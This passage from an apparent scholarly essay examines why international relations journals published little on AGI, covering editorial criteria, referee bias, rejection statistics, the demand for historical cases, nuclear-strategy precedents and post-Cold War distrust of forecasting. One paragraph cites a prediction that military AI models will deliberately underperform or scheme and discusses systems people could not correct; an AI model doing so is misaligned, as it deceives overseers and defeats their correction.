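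Several other criteria help the paper on dominance. The editors of *International Security* strongly prefer new conclusions or new evidence, favor broad topics of major interest, and want articles that challenge conventional wisdom. Since 2014 an author has needed to add something to Bostrom's book to count as original, but that isn't hard, because Bostrom said relatively little about how states would respond to a leader in AI. The paper plainly challenges conventional wisdom, but the referees who judge that challenge are likely to hold the conventional view.

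The preference for articles with a shelf life of "perhaps a decade or more" is harder to satisfy. A paper that predicts AGI by a certain year may soon turn out to be wrong. The author could leave out the date and argue only about what would follow if one state got AGI well before the rest. That argument might stay relevant longer than an article about current systems. Payne, for example, gave up one of his main claims about the limits of AI within about a year. Editors who applied this criterion consistently would have had to worry about articles on narrow AI too.

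The editors of *International Security* also reject short, undocumented papers that are mainly opinion and advocacy. They would probably have rejected Aschenbrenner's call for the free world to beat China to superintelligence on these grounds, whatever its merits. Lynn-Jones writes that in its first five years, from 1976, the journal published short articles, often by current or aspiring policymakers, that argued for policies with little or no documentation. By the time anyone was writing about AGI and world politics, the editors had long since switched to longer, documented research, and they were receiving "a plethora" of short policy papers that Lynn-Jones thought belonged in *Foreign Affairs* or *Foreign Policy*.

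The imaginary paper avoids this problem by being long and carefully argued, but it conflicts with the rule against highly technical articles that few readers could follow. Its first premise, a very fast rise in AI capability, needs support from a model like Bostrom's. Referees can fairly call the premise mere assertion if the author omits the model, but many readers will be lost if the author includes all of it. The best solution may be to summarize the model plainly and put the calculations in an online appendix, which *International Security* allows.

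The journal has published technical work when the evidence was good. Lynn-Jones cites Theodore Postol, who argued in 1992, using reports of damage on the ground, that American Patriot missiles had shot down few, if any, Iraqi Scuds in the Gulf War. The manufacturer, Raytheon, objected so strongly that it paid to send a longer version of its reply to every subscriber. A decade later the US secretary of defense conceded that the Patriot "didn't work" in that war. Nobody can collect evidence about AGI comparable to Postol's damage reports from a real war.

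In the guide, Johnson also asks authors to document statements of fact, state the limits of their claims and answer legitimate counterarguments. The paper can do all of this. It can document spending on AI, progress on tests and governments' stated intentions, but not the event it is about. Whether other evidence can make up for that depends on the discipline's methods.

The editors of *Security Studies* encourage authors to discuss policy implications but exclude work that is "primarily policy oriented". They want an article to answer an analytical question, such as why states sometimes fail to balance against a rising power, and to join a debate that IR scholars are already having. The editors of *International Security*, by contrast, routinely ask for policy recommendations in the conclusion. A manuscript could make the same argument in either journal but would need a different emphasis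 for each.

Neither journal's written criteria rule out AGI as a subject, but they do rule out many of the forms in which people have written about it, such as manifestos and technical reports. The paper most likely to pass screening would be a conditional argument by someone who knows the IR literature, and a scholar could have written such a paper at any time since 2014. But most of the criteria are matters of degree, so editors could apply them generously or strictly.

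Editors' sense of what is topical probably affects how they screen manuscripts. Lynn-Jones notes that "editorial agendas are often event-driven", and that the journals published more on terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. AGI had no comparable event before ChatGPT. In *A Message from the Executive Editor of International Security* (2022), published on the IR blog Duck of Minerva, Jacqueline Hazelton listed the subjects the journal was covering, including environmental security, regime change and competition with China. AI was not among them, although the journal published Goldfarb and Lindsay's article the same year. The omission is at most slight evidence of a lack of interest, since she also invited work on security "broadly writ", whatever its subject.

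### Referees and their views

A paper that meets a journal's written criteria can still get a hostile referee. In *Reviewing Blues* (2019), the historian Francis Gavin, who chairs the editorial board of the *Texas National Security Review*, describes submitting an article on policymaking under President Kennedy. One referee, who had taken part in the events, thought Gavin had no idea what had happened. The review was meant to be anonymous, but the journal had forgotten to remove the initials "CK" from the handwritten report, and Gavin recognised the handwriting of Carl Kaysen. The journal rejected the article, for which Kaysen's papers were a main source.

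Something similar could happen to a paper on AGI. Editors tend to choose referees who have published on the subject, and those who had published on AI and war had mostly set AGI aside. Some of them might have been sympathetic, such as Horowitz, who later helped put together a collection on AGI. Goldfarb and Lindsay would have had more reason to object, since their argument depends on machines leaving judgment to people. Such an objection isn't necessarily unfair, because it might be correct, but authors who share the referee's assumptions don't have to answer it.

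Gavin asks referees to consider whether they are rejecting a paper because its evidence is weak or because it "doesn't comport with your long-held views". He also wonders whether the system makes scholars, especially young ones, choose safe projects. Gavin has long experience of peer review, but he offers no figures and is not writing about any particular subject.

Referees also don't have the final say. In *The Decision Letter, Part I* (Duck of Minerva, 2019), Daniel Nexon, who led *International Studies Quarterly* from 2014 to 2018, argues that the overwhelming majority of submissions could become publishable in a prestigious journal with enough revision. But editors receive far too many papers to allow for this, so they reject those that need a lot of work. He adds that peer review is poor at telling good papers apart. If papers had objective scores out of 100, a 70 might get better reports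 than an 85. Editors must then rely on their own judgment, including what Nexon calls "often idiosyncratic considerations".

This disadvantages a paper on an unfamiliar subject, which is likely to need more revision and explanation than one on nuclear deterrence. Nexon also mentions referees who object in principle to survey experiments, and warns that a journal that publishes such work must treat their reports with care. A referee could likewise object in principle to any paper about a technology that doesn't exist yet. An editor would have less reason to discount that objection if the journal had never published such a paper.

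### How much the silence proves

The lack of AGI articles isn't proof of hostility, because a selective journal could reject every paper on the subject without any bias. Suppose *Security Studies* treats papers on AGI like any others, so that each has a 7.5% chance of acceptance and a 92.5% chance of rejection. If it received five a year for five years, the probability that it would reject all 25 is 0.925^25, or about 14%. If it received two a year over the same period, the probability that it would reject all 10 is 0.925^10, or about 46%.

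The table repeats the calculation for different numbers of papers and different acceptance rates. *Security Studies* gives an acceptance rate of 7.5% in its guidelines, while its publisher reports 11%, the share of one year's final decisions that were acceptances. The lowest rate in the table, 3.75%, is for papers with half the 7.5% chance of acceptance.

| AGI papers submitted in five years | All fail at 3.75% acceptance | All fail at 7.5% acceptance | All fail at 11% acceptance |
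|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 46% | 31% |
| 25 | 38% | 14% | 5% |
| 50 | 15% | 2% | 0.3% |

The absence of published papers on AGI is stronger evidence that editors reject the topic when more such papers have been submitted. After 25 submissions, finding none published is about seven times as likely if editors reject every paper on AGI as it is if they treat these papers like any others, which is fairly strong evidence of a ban. After ten submissions, it is only about twice as likely. If nobody submitted a paper on AGI, none would have been published either way, so the absence is no evidence about the editors.

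Any bias is also unlikely to amount to a total ban. If editors and referees halved the chances of papers on AGI, the probability of ten submissions all being rejected would be 68% instead of 46%, and an outside observer could hardly tell the difference. A lower acceptance rate could have causes other than prejudice. Papers by philosophers or computer scientists, for example, might have done worse than average because they didn't engage with the IR literature.

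The calculation also assumes that each paper's outcome is independent of the others, but the same editors may handle many of them, and the same few experts may referee them. Suppose there is an even chance that the editors are open to AGI and accept 15% of such papers, or are closed to it and accept none. The average chance of acceptance is still 7.5%, but the probability that all 25 papers are rejected rises from 14% to about 51%.

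The absence of AGI articles from several journals may not be much stronger evidence than their absence from one, because authors usually send a rejected paper to another journal. If each of the six leading journals received ten papers on AGI and accepted 7.5% on average, the chance of 60 independent rejections would be under 1%. But the 60 submissions might be the same ten papers, each rejected six times for the same weakness. The lack of articles across the whole field still needs an explanation, but it doesn't show whether editors, referees or authors are responsible.

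### The papers that nobody counts

None of this evidence shows how many papers on AGI the journals received. In *What Happens at the Journal Office Stays at the Journal Office* (2011), Stephen Yoder and Brittany Bramlett show that political scientists have often faced the same problem. Scholars had used counts of published articles to accuse journals of bias against certain methods and topics, but a journal can't publish work that nobody submits. When Yoder and Bramlett checked the websites of 30 leading political science journals, only ten gave even basic information such as the usual time to a decision. They suggest some innocent reasons: editors must protect the anonymity of review, records get lost when a journal moves to a new university, and many editors don't see why anyone would want the data.

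Nedal and Nexon compared submissions to *International Studies Quarterly* with the articles it accepted from 2013 to 2016. About 36% of accepted articles had a female author, as did 36% of submissions. They concluded that the gender gap in publication came mostly, if not entirely, from differences in who submitted rather than from bias in review. They added that women might be submitting less because they expected bias at the journal, and cautioned that their data were too crude to settle the matter.

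Scholars who expect a paper on AGI to be rejected may not submit it, and the lack of such papers may make the subject look even less welcome to others. The journals' own advice may reinforce this. *International Security* tells authors to look at recent issues before submitting, and says its editors rarely seek out articles on a particular topic. A scholar who followed this advice with a paper on AGI in 2019 could reasonably have decided not to submit it. The journal also lets authors email a summary to ask whether a paper would suit it. A discouraging reply could lead an author not to submit, and the paper would then be missing from any count of submissions.

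Many authors might decide not to submit to journals even if they expected no bias. An average paper sent to six journals in turn, each with a 7.5% acceptance rate, would be rejected by all six about 63% of the time. At three to four months each, six decisions could take almost two years. A political scientist seeking tenure might accept those odds because a publication would help their career so much. A researcher at an AI company or a think tank, who could put the same argument online within a week, has much less reason to. Gavin advises authors to persist and recalls that one of his own pieces was rejected four times before it was published, but he also had an academic career that publication could help.

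Better records would help only if they sorted papers by subject. *International Security* offers an editorial report covering submission numbers, acceptance rates and decision times from 2013 to 2023, but these figures don't show how many papers were about AGI. *International Studies Quarterly* kept unusually detailed records, but its categories, such as international security and IR theory, were too broad to identify a paper on AGI.

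Referee reports would be more informative still, but they are confidential for good reason. Referees might be less candid if they expected publication, and so few people were writing about AGI that readers could often guess who wrote a rejected paper. Authors are freer to describe the reports they receive, as Gavin did, but those who speak up may have had the worst experiences. More simply, editors could search the titles and abstracts in their submission systems for "AGI" and "superintelligence" and publish the yearly totals without identifying anyone.

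## The demand for historical cases

A referee can accept that AGI would matter a great deal and still object that the author has no evidence about it. Evidence in IR usually means past events. A scholar works out what should have happened if a theory is right, then checks whether it did. Most published work follows this pattern, though the editors of *International Security* and *Security Studies* don't state it as a rule in their guidelines. A scholar writing about AGI therefore has few past events to use as evidence.

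### How scholars test a theory

Suppose a scholar thinks that the side with more nuclear weapons tends to win crises. To test this, the scholar needs crises in which the balance of weapons differed, to see whether the outcomes varied with the balance. The scholar can gather many crises into a dataset and look for a statistical relationship, or study a few of them closely.

The political scientist Alexander George set out a well-known way of comparing a few cases in a 1979 essay, which comes first among the works on method that *International Security*'s guide for contributors recommends. George called it structured, focused comparison. It is structured because the scholar asks the same questions of every case, and focused because the questions cover only what bears on the theory. The steps are roughly these:

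1. Define the class of events that the theory covers, here crises between nuclear powers.
2. Choose cases from that class that differ in the supposed cause, the outcome or both.
3. Write a short list of questions to ask of every case. How many weapons could each side deliver? What did each have at stake? Which side gave way?
4. Answer them from documents, memoirs and earlier histories.
5. Compare the answers, and check whether some other difference between the cases explains the outcomes better.

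The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but the two were much closer to equal by the Middle East crisis of 1973. Soviet leaders gave way both times, first by withdrawing their missiles from Cuba and then by dropping a threat to send troops to the Middle East. The same outcome under different nuclear balances counts against the hypothesis that nuclear superiority helps a state prevail in a crisis, though two cases can't refute a claim about what tends to happen.

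Process tracing examines a single case in detail. The scholar first sets out the chain of events by which the cause should have produced the outcome, and does the same for rival explanations. Each event should have left some trace, such as a remark in the minutes of a meeting, and the scholar searches the archives for these traces. If American superiority decided the Cuban crisis, records of Soviet deliberations should show leaders worrying about it before they withdrew the missiles. Process tracing can also take account of timing. *What We Do, and Why it Matters* (Gavin 2014) suggests that President Kennedy might have acted very differently, even with the same military balance, if he had had to decide on 16 October rather than after almost two weeks of discussion. A dataset that records the whole crisis as one line would not show when decisions were made.

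Scholars also grade their tests by difficulty. A correct theory should pass a "hoop" test easily, so failing it is damaging and passing it proves little. Lynn-Jones applied one to his own journal in an informal essay on whether scholarly articles influence policy. He reasoned that *International Security* tries harder than its rivals to be useful to governments, so if even its articles had contributed nothing to policy debates, there would be good reason to doubt that any journal's had. A scholar trained to think this way will naturally ask what the test is for a claim about AGI.

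### What the leading journals publish

The TRIP database gives some idea of how common this approach has become. Maliniak and colleagues coded an article as positivist if its author treated claims as testable, looked for causes and aimed at something like scientific method. By that measure, about 58% of articles in the 12 leading journals were positivist in 1980 and almost 90% were in 2006. In a survey that year, 70% of American IR scholars described their own work as positivist. Among specialists in international security, who would be the most likely referees for a paper on AGI and dominance, 86% did.

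These figures don't directly measure a demand for cases. An author who derived a testable prediction about AGI could count as positivist without having any cases. Much of the increase also came from a decline in articles that described events without any theory, which made up 47% of the total in 1980 and 7% in 2006. The coding was fairly rough, since the first two coders agreed only about 70% of the time and a senior coder settled the rest.

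Maliniak and colleagues had a separate category for articles that develop ideas without a formal model or much evidence, which is where most writing on AGI would belong. That category's share of articles peaked at 23% in 1997 and then fell. Statistical work overtook case studies in 2002. By 2006, only 29% of articles used qualitative methods, although 69% of scholars said these were their main methods.

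The journals differed a good deal, however. Articles of this conceptual kind made up 41% of those in the *European Journal of International Relations* from its founding in 1995 to 2006, and 23% of those in *Security Studies*. A purely theoretical paper on AGI would have had better prospects at these two journals than the overall trend suggests, at least on method.

*Is Multi-Method Research More Convincing Than Single-Method Research?* (Peez 2023) used an updated version of the database, with 9,033 articles from 1980 to 2018. Of these, 7,729 (86%) were neither purely conceptual nor about methodology. The share that combined case studies with statistics rose from 2.4% in 1980–2000 to 7.5% in 2014–18. So in the first years after Bostrom's book, a growing minority of authors offered two kinds of evidence about the past, while an author writing on AGI had neither. But about one in seven articles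 over the whole period was purely conceptual or about methodology, so the demand for cases was not an absolute bar.

The cases can be recent. Maliniak and colleagues found that 63% of articles used evidence from the ten years before publication. Scholars, like editors, also follow events, and 84% said that major events had led them to adjust their research.

### Why AGI has no cases

The hypothesis that the first state to have AGI will dominate the rest can't be tested with the usual statistical methods, because no state has ever had AGI. In a simple regression, a statistician estimates the effect of a cause by dividing its covariance with the outcome (how far the two vary together) by its variance (how far the cause varies on its own). Here both are zero, so the estimate is undefined, and adding more cases without AGI would not change that. The outcome doesn't vary either, since no state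 has ever dominated the whole world.

Structured comparison fails for the same reason, since no one had AGI in any past case and the cases therefore don't differ in who had it. Process tracing fails because there are no records of a government deciding how to use an AGI it possessed.

Whether any cases exist depends partly on how AGI is defined. If Jensen Huang was right in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, scholars now have their first case. But it would be a poor test of the claim about dominance. It is only months old, and because customers in many countries can use the systems, it couldn't show what happens when only one state has AGI.

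An author could instead test the premises separately. Bostrom's comparison of American and Soviet weapons programmes and Horowitz's work on aircraft carriers both bear on how long a leader stays ahead. There is no such precedent for the argument's distinctive premise, that capability will rise very fast as AI systems improve themselves. Evidence for the other two premises can't make up for that, because the conclusion depends on all three.

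The claim about control is slightly easier to study, because small failures do occur. *The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher 2025) predicts that armed forces testing advanced AI will have to deal with models that deliberately underperform or scheme. Nuclear scholars have studied similar failures. No accident has started a nuclear war, but Scott Sagan and Eric Schlosser, among others, have documented many mistakes and near misses, and *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age* (Gavin 2019) treats their work as evidence about how great the danger was. Scholars could study AI failures the same way. But people noticed and corrected the failures available to study, while the argument concerns a system they couldn't correct. A long record of corrected failures might show that the danger is real, or that people are good at containing it.

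### Borrowing cases from other technologies

Authors who lack direct historical cases can use analogous ones. Dumbacher classes AGI as an information technology and contrasts it with "kinetic" technologies, which have direct physical effects. Arms control has usually relied on what other states can observe, such as weapons tests or missile numbers, and software gives them much less to observe. States have a poor record of controlling information technologies, so Dumbacher expects weak controls on AGI as well. The table lists some of the precedents.

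| If AGI resembles | Dumbacher's class | International controls |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | Kinetic | Non-Proliferation Treaty, bilateral arms control |
| Chemical compounds | Kinetic | Chemical Weapons Convention, with an organisation to oversee it |
| Aviation | Kinetic | Chicago Convention, International Civil Aviation Organization |
| Autonomy | Kinetic | A political declaration |
| Radio spectrum | Non-kinetic | Spectrum regulations, International Telecommunication Union |
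| The internet | Non-kinetic | UN expert reports, confidence-building measures |
| Automation | Non-kinetic | None |

Kinetic technologies have generally attracted stronger controls than non-kinetic ones, but the prediction for AGI depends almost entirely on which technology it is grouped with. An AGI that ran weapons might belong with autonomy, which Dumbacher counts as kinetic even though states have agreed only a political declaration on it. Radio is the opposite exception, since it is non-kinetic but governed by a binding treaty, the international radio regulations. Dumbacher also accepts that AGI could cause strategic surprise if someone connected it to a weapon. This is a large concession, because the argument about dominance assumes that the leading state would connect AGI to weapons.

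Drezner (2019) offered a more general way of choosing a precedent in *Technological change and international relations*, arguing that a technology's effects on world politics depend on its nature and on how far the public sector drives innovation. His two main examples were nuclear weapons and the internet. AGI fits neither neatly, because private companies are developing it but governments may come to treat it as a weapon. The two precedents also differ on whether a leader keeps its lead. The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, whereas a few American companies still dominate much of the internet even though it has spread to almost every country.

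An analogy between two technologies is good evidence only if they share the property that produced the historical result. With AGI, the main property in dispute is the ability to do the work of scientists and strategists, including improving AI, and no earlier technology had it. A sceptic who compares AGI to electricity and a believer who compares it to the atomic bomb have each assumed the most important point, that the two technologies are alike in the relevant way, before looking at any history.

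### Models, wargames and survey experiments

A formal model does not need historical cases. Suppose a state holds half of something worth 1, and its rival is close to having AGI. If the state waits, there is a probability *q* that the rival gets AGI and takes everything, so waiting is worth 0.5(1 − *q*) on average. If the state attacks now, it has a 40% chance of winning everything, and the war reduces its payoff by 0.2 whether it wins or loses, so attacking is worth 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 on average. The state does better by attacking when 0.5(1 − *q*) is less than 0.2, or when *q* is above 60%.

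The model shows that a state could have reason to start a war it would probably lose, which isn't obvious. It also shows that the author would need to know *q*, but nobody can say whether it is 5% or 95%. A referee who doubts that AGI would bring dominance is disputing that number. The cost of war matters just as much. If the rival could retaliate with nuclear weapons, attacking might never be worthwhile, however high *q* was.

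Models are an accepted but minority method in IR. Maliniak and colleagues found them in 13% of articles from 1980 to 2006, but only 2% of scholars called modelling their main method. *International Security*'s guide also quotes a warning by the IR theorist Hans Morgenthau against hiding in "the trivial, the formal, the methodological, the purely theoretical". AGI is not a trivial subject, but a paper on it that consisted only of equations might seem to fit the rest of that description.

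Scholars can create new evidence with wargames and survey experiments. For example, a scholar could tell a random half of 1,000 people that a rival state is six months from AGI, and the other half that it is six months from a better fighter aircraft. If 45% of the first group and 30% of the second support sabotaging the rival's programme, the difference of 15 percentage points is an estimate of how much more support the AGI description produces. Random assignment makes this causal inference sound, which is not possible in most historical studies.

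However, the inference is only about how people react to a description of AGI. Members of the public may also react differently from officials who would have to live with the consequences. Wargames can use real officials and let them respond to each other over several moves, but somebody still has to decide what the AGI can do. If a player orders it to find the enemy's submarines, the umpire must decide whether it succeeds, and the result of the game may depend on that decision.

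These methods are best suited to questions about belief, such as whether fear of a rival's AGI could lead a government to attack. Scholars can study that fear now, because it can arise before AGI exists. Such research would be useful to IR, but it wouldn't show whether the fear was justified.

### Conditional arguments

An author can also assume that AGI has certain properties and ask what established theories imply. James Fearon did something like this when he argued, as Dumbacher reports, that AGI cannot supplant the nuclear revolution.

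The weakness of this method is that scholars developed and tested the established theories in a world without AGI. A theory of deterrence may hold for governments whose leaders take days to decide, but be little help in understanding AI systems that act in seconds. TRIP recognises a related method, the counterfactual, in which a scholar supposes that some past fact had been different. A scholar might ask, for example, whether the First World War would have happened without the assassination in Sarajevo. That changes one event in a well-documented world, but adding AGI to the present may change nearly everything else, and scholars have no record to check those other changes against.

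Still, IR has always had room for theory. The TRIP coders named Kenneth Waltz and Alexander Wendt, two of the field's most famous theorists, as examples of the conceptual approach, and Peez notes that theoretical work is generally the most cited in IR. John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt complained in a 2013 article in the *European Journal of International Relations* that their colleagues were testing hypotheses at the expense of developing theory, and Lynn-Jones cites the article with approval. An author with a good conditional argument about AGI could therefore have cited senior scholars in its defence.

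### Nuclear strategy began without cases

The main counterexample to the demand for cases is nuclear deterrence theory, one of the best-known bodies of theory in IR. Bernard Brodie edited *The Absolute Weapon* in 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He argued that one bomb, or at most a few, could destroy a city and that no defence was likely to stop every bomber. He expected other countries to have bombs within five to ten years. A state that attacked another nuclear power would then have to expect to lose its own cities, even if it had more bombs. He concluded that the main purpose of armed forces, which had been to win wars, would have to be to prevent them.

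This was almost entirely deduction. American aircraft dropped two atomic bombs within a week in August 1945, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since, as Gavin (2020) points out in *How Dangerous?*. Brodie could learn from those attacks what the bomb did to a city, but not whether the fear of retaliation would prevent war, because Japan couldn't retaliate.

Nuclear strategy gained prominence despite the lack of cases. RAND and Harvard's research centre drew in natural scientists, engineers, social scientists and even people from the humanities, according to CNAS (2014), a Washington think tank, and others saw the nuclear strategists as model scholar-practitioners. Late in the Cold War, Avey (2023) recounts, scholars extended the basic insights about deterrence into the theory of the nuclear revolution. They reasoned that if nuclear states cannot defeat each other, security becomes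 more abundant, arms races become pointless, and allies and territory matter less. Jacques Hymans, introducing a roundtable for H-Diplo (2013), an online forum for diplomatic historians, later described Gavin's book *Nuclear Statecraft* as a challenge to the "dominance" of rational deterrence theory.

The comparison with AGI is weaker because nuclear strategists were working before the demand for tests had spread through the journals, and many of them worked at think tanks. Even in 1980, descriptive articles were the most common kind in the leading IR journals. Brodie appeared in early issues of *International Security*, when its editors still published short pieces with little documentation. His career shows that valuable theory can begin without cases, but it doesn't show that a refereed journal would have published him in 2014.

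The other difference is that the strategists knew more about their technology. The bomb existed, investigators could measure the damage in two cities, and physicists could calculate what a larger bomb would do. Strategists who wanted more bombs and those who wanted to abolish them would have agreed on these facts, so they could concentrate on how governments would respond. Writers on AGI disagree about both how governments would respond and what the technology would be able to do.

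That gap has narrowed since 2014. Scholars can now use general-purpose AI systems and measure their abilities, for example on the scale where GPT-5 scored 57%. But nobody has a reliable way to estimate military power from a test score, whereas someone who knows a bomb's explosive power can estimate the damage to a city fairly well.

### How good is the evidence on nuclear weapons?

Scholars have had decades to gather better evidence for nuclear theory, but Gavin thinks they still have very little. The theory's most important claim is that nuclear weapons prevented a third world war. To test that claim, scholars must explain why something did not happen, which he calls a "methodological nightmare". He finds the idea of deterrence intuitively compelling, but thinks there are other credible explanations for the peace.

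He also argues that nuclear weapons caused some of the crises they supposedly helped contain. The Cuban missile crisis could not have happened without them. The Soviet Union may have started the Berlin crises of 1958 to 1961 because the United States was moving to arm West German forces with nuclear weapons. If so, scholars can't simply count each crisis that ended peacefully as a success for deterrence.

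Statistical studies of nuclear crises have not settled the matter. CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, summarised two that asked slightly different questions and reached divergent conclusions. Matthew Kroenig found that nuclear superiority and which side has more at stake both help determine who wins. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that nuclear weapons are weak tools for forcing an adversary to do something, because the threat to use them is generally not credible.

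Gavin objected to both studies. They had 52 and 210 cases, and some, such as crises over Haiti and El Salvador, may have had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. In his view, neither study could explain the standoff of 1958 to 1962, the most dangerous one. He was more interested in outliers than in the average crisis, and that preference would suit anyone writing about the first AGI.

His objection about selection is probably the most serious, because collecting more crises wouldn't remove it. Suppose nuclear weapons prevent 80 of 100 confrontations from starting. A dataset of crises will contain only the other 20, which began because the challengers were unusually determined or thought the threat was empty. If nuclear states win half of those, the weapons will look weak, even though they prevented 80 crises.

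Kroenig, Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that qualitative methods are especially poor at establishing causes. Gavin responded by quoting passages from the three scholars' earlier work in which they had used case studies to establish causes. Both sides have a point, since a historian of one crisis can't observe how it would have gone without nuclear weapons either. Robert Jervis, one of the scholars most closely associated with the nuclear revolution, said in a 2014 lecture that the impact of nuclear weapons on world politics was "hard to discern". War on the Rocks' *Must We Mean What We Say?*, an essay on American nuclear policy, says that people often base statements about the influence of these weapons on "little more than guesswork".

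### Should a paper on AGI have to pass the test?

The nuclear example gives some support to the demand for cases. The theory of the nuclear revolution implied that arms races were pointless, but Jervis noted that American leaders had chosen strategies and deployments that seemed to disregard it. He wondered whether scholars had been "prescribing when they thought they were describing". An author who deduces what a rational government should do can easily come to believe that governments will do it. Much of the argument about AGI also rests on what a rational state or machine would do, and without cases to test it against, an author may never have to give up an argument that is wrong.

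The demand also has a serious drawback. Scholars who had waited for a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed sides would have had nothing to say about how to prevent one. If the first state to have AGI could dominate the others for good, the first case would come too late to be useful. Lynn-Jones repeats an old story about a man who loses his keys at night and looks for them under a streetlight because that is the only place he can see. He uses it to criticize his own habit of drawing on the journal he edited, but it applies equally to a field that studies only what has already happened.

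A referee who accepts nuclear deterrence theory can't consistently reject a paper on AGI just because it has no historical cases. The better objection is that nobody knows what AGI will be able to do, whereas Brodie knew what the bomb could do. This objection is still hard to answer, but an author can try by stating exactly which abilities the argument requires and giving evidence for each one.

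## Distrust of forecasting since the end of the Cold War

Most papers on AGI make claims about the future, and the end of the Cold War gave IR scholars good reason to be wary of such claims. On 9 November 1989 East Germany opened the Berlin Wall. Germany reunified within a year, and in December 1991 the Soviet Union broke up. The rivalry between the two nuclear-armed blocs had been the field's central subject for four decades, yet no major theory had led scholars to expect one side to give it up peacefully.

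A few individuals came closer than the theories to predicting the Soviet collapse. Andrei Amalrik, a Soviet dissident, asked in a 1970 book whether the country would survive until 1984, and the American sociologist Randall Collins predicted its collapse as early as 1980. But Vasquez (1998) notes in *The Power of Power Politics* that Amalrik expected a war with China to cause the collapse, and that Collins also predicted an all-out war between the two superpowers.

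In *Prediction, Explanation, and the Soviet Exit from the Cold War*, J. David Singer recalls a scenario he published in 1986, in which the United States fires a nuclear missile at an East German city in October 1988. The Soviet Union publicises the devastation instead of retaliating, Americans vote out their government, and the rivalry winds down. Singer was about right on the year the rivalry would wind down but wrong about nearly everything else, so a correct date is poor evidence that a forecaster understands what is going on.

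### Gaddis's charge against the field

In the winter 1992/93 issue of *International Security*, the historian John Lewis Gaddis faulted IR theory for failing to anticipate the end of the Cold War. He examined the work of behavioural scholars, who look for statistical regularities across many wars and crises; structural theorists, who explain what states do by the distribution of power; and evolutionary theorists, who study how the international system changes over long periods. Many of these scholars had treated forecasting as a mark of scientific success, but Gaddis concluded that they had forecast no better than people who used older and less formal methods.

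He wanted the field to keep thinking about the future, using narrative, analogy and imagination as well as theory and calculation. Writers on AGI do roughly this. Anyone who cites 1989 as a reason to keep forward-looking papers out of the journals is drawing a different lesson from it than he did.

Singer, one of Gaddis's main targets, conceded the failure but disputed its cause. Statistical researchers were looking for patterns across many countries and a century or more of history, so few of them were studying the Soviet Union. Singer thought foundations, the press and government agencies had rewarded Soviet specialists for conventional views, which ruled out a Soviet retreat.

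In 1985 an academic group linked to the Unification Church (the "Moonies") held a conference in Geneva on "Post-Soviet Russia". Singer and several colleagues declined to attend because they distrusted the sponsors and the ardent cold warriors taking part. When he later read the four volumes that came out of it, he found serious work and wrote that he owed the organisers an apology. He had judged the idea of a post-Soviet Russia by its backers, and it proved right. Scholars who avoid AGI because of its association with hype could be making the same mistake, though many ideas with disreputable backers are wrong.

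Vasquez blames theory rather than method. Most experts on Soviet policy shared the assumptions of realism, the school which holds that states compete for power and security because no world government protects them. These experts assumed that a state would make large concessions only as a trick, so they were slow to believe that Mikhail Gorbachev meant what he said.

### What realists said before and after

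Richard Ned Lebow's *The long peace, the end of the cold war* (1994), published in *International Organization*, was the fullest attack on realism. Lebow, who had interviewed Gorbachev and several of his advisers, argued that leaders who feared the consequences of international anarchy, the lack of a world government, had set out to change the system. If they could do that, anarchy does not force states into permanent rivalry. He also complained that realists had explained the Soviet retreat only after it happened.

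Vasquez shows why that complaint is serious. Before Gorbachev came to power in 1985, realists and other Western analysts widely expected a declining Soviet Union to become more aggressive. In 1982 the strategist Edward Luttwak predicted that economic pressure at home would make it more dangerous to its neighbours, especially in Asia. When the Soviet Union began to retreat instead, Kenneth Waltz, the leading structural realist, explained the retreat partly by the decline in Soviet power. Realists had therefore used the same cause to predict aggression and to explain retreat, so their theory gave no guidance about which to expect.

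One of the realists' two main defences was that a theory explains general patterns and does not predict particular events. Waltz's theory concerns how the number of great powers affects the way states behave, and Waltz was still defending that connection in 2000. The theory might describe a world of two superpowers correctly without predicting when one of them would give up. Singer, who was not a realist, also denied that prediction is the decisive test of a theory. Ptolemy's astronomy wrongly put the Earth at the centre of the universe, yet it predicted the movements of the planets well enough for practical use.

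The other defence was that a single event can't refute a theory. Vasquez attributes this argument to Waltz and Robert Keohane, and accepts its logic but thinks it concedes too much. William Wohlforth, who defended a different version of realism, admitted that if realism offered no explanation of the end of the Cold War, people could doubt its relevance to the whole postwar period.

A single event can weaken a theory considerably if a rival theory gave that event a higher probability. Suppose one theory had put the chance of a peaceful Soviet retreat in the 1980s at 2%, and another had put it at 10%. The retreat would then have made the second theory five times as credible, relative to the first, as it was before. Nobody could make this calculation in 1991 because the theorists had not published such probabilities. IR scholars who dislike the probabilities in writing on AGI might consider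 that a few such numbers would have made this debate much shorter.

### Scenarios as a substitute

Steven Bernstein, Lebow, Janice Gross Stein and Steven Weber drew the most radical conclusion in "God Gave Physics the Easy Problems", which the *European Journal of International Relations* published in 2000. They thought that fifty years of well-funded theorising had produced few reliable results. Even the firmest generalisations, such as the finding that neighbouring states are more likely to fight each other, were close to trivial and had important exceptions. Physicists can predict because they often study closed systems with few variables. In world politics, chance events change the course of history, and people learn from predictions and act differently. The four scholars thought evolutionary biology was a better model, since biologists can explain how a species arose even though they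 cannot predict which will arise next.

They proposed that scholars write scenarios, meaning several different accounts of how the future might unfold. Applied to AGI, the method would go roughly like this:

1. Separate what is fairly settled from what is uncertain. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, for example, but nobody knows how fast AI will improve or how easily a rival could copy the leader's system.
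2. Combine the main uncertainties. Fast or slow progress, with easy or difficult copying, gives four possible worlds.
3. Write a causal story for each, saying who does what and why.
4. List early signs that would show which story events are following. If copying is easy, rivals should match each new system within months.
5. Check the signs as time passes, and revise or drop the stories that no longer fit.

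Only one of the four worlds, where progress is fast and copying is difficult, looks much like the one in Bostrom's argument for a decisive strategic advantage. Scholars could use this format to take that world seriously without claiming that it is the likely one.

Scenarios have a mixed record too. In *Conclusion*, Katzenstein (2025) reread a 2003 book by Peter Schwartz, a well-known scenario practitioner, twenty years after it came out. Schwartz was right that migration, computing and climate change would be important. But he also expected China to embrace order in its foreign policy and Americans to regain trust in their government, and Katzenstein judges both expectations to have been remarkably wrong. The method also makes it easy to avoid being wrong, since an author with four scenarios can usually point to one that came close, and Step 4 is the only real protection against that.

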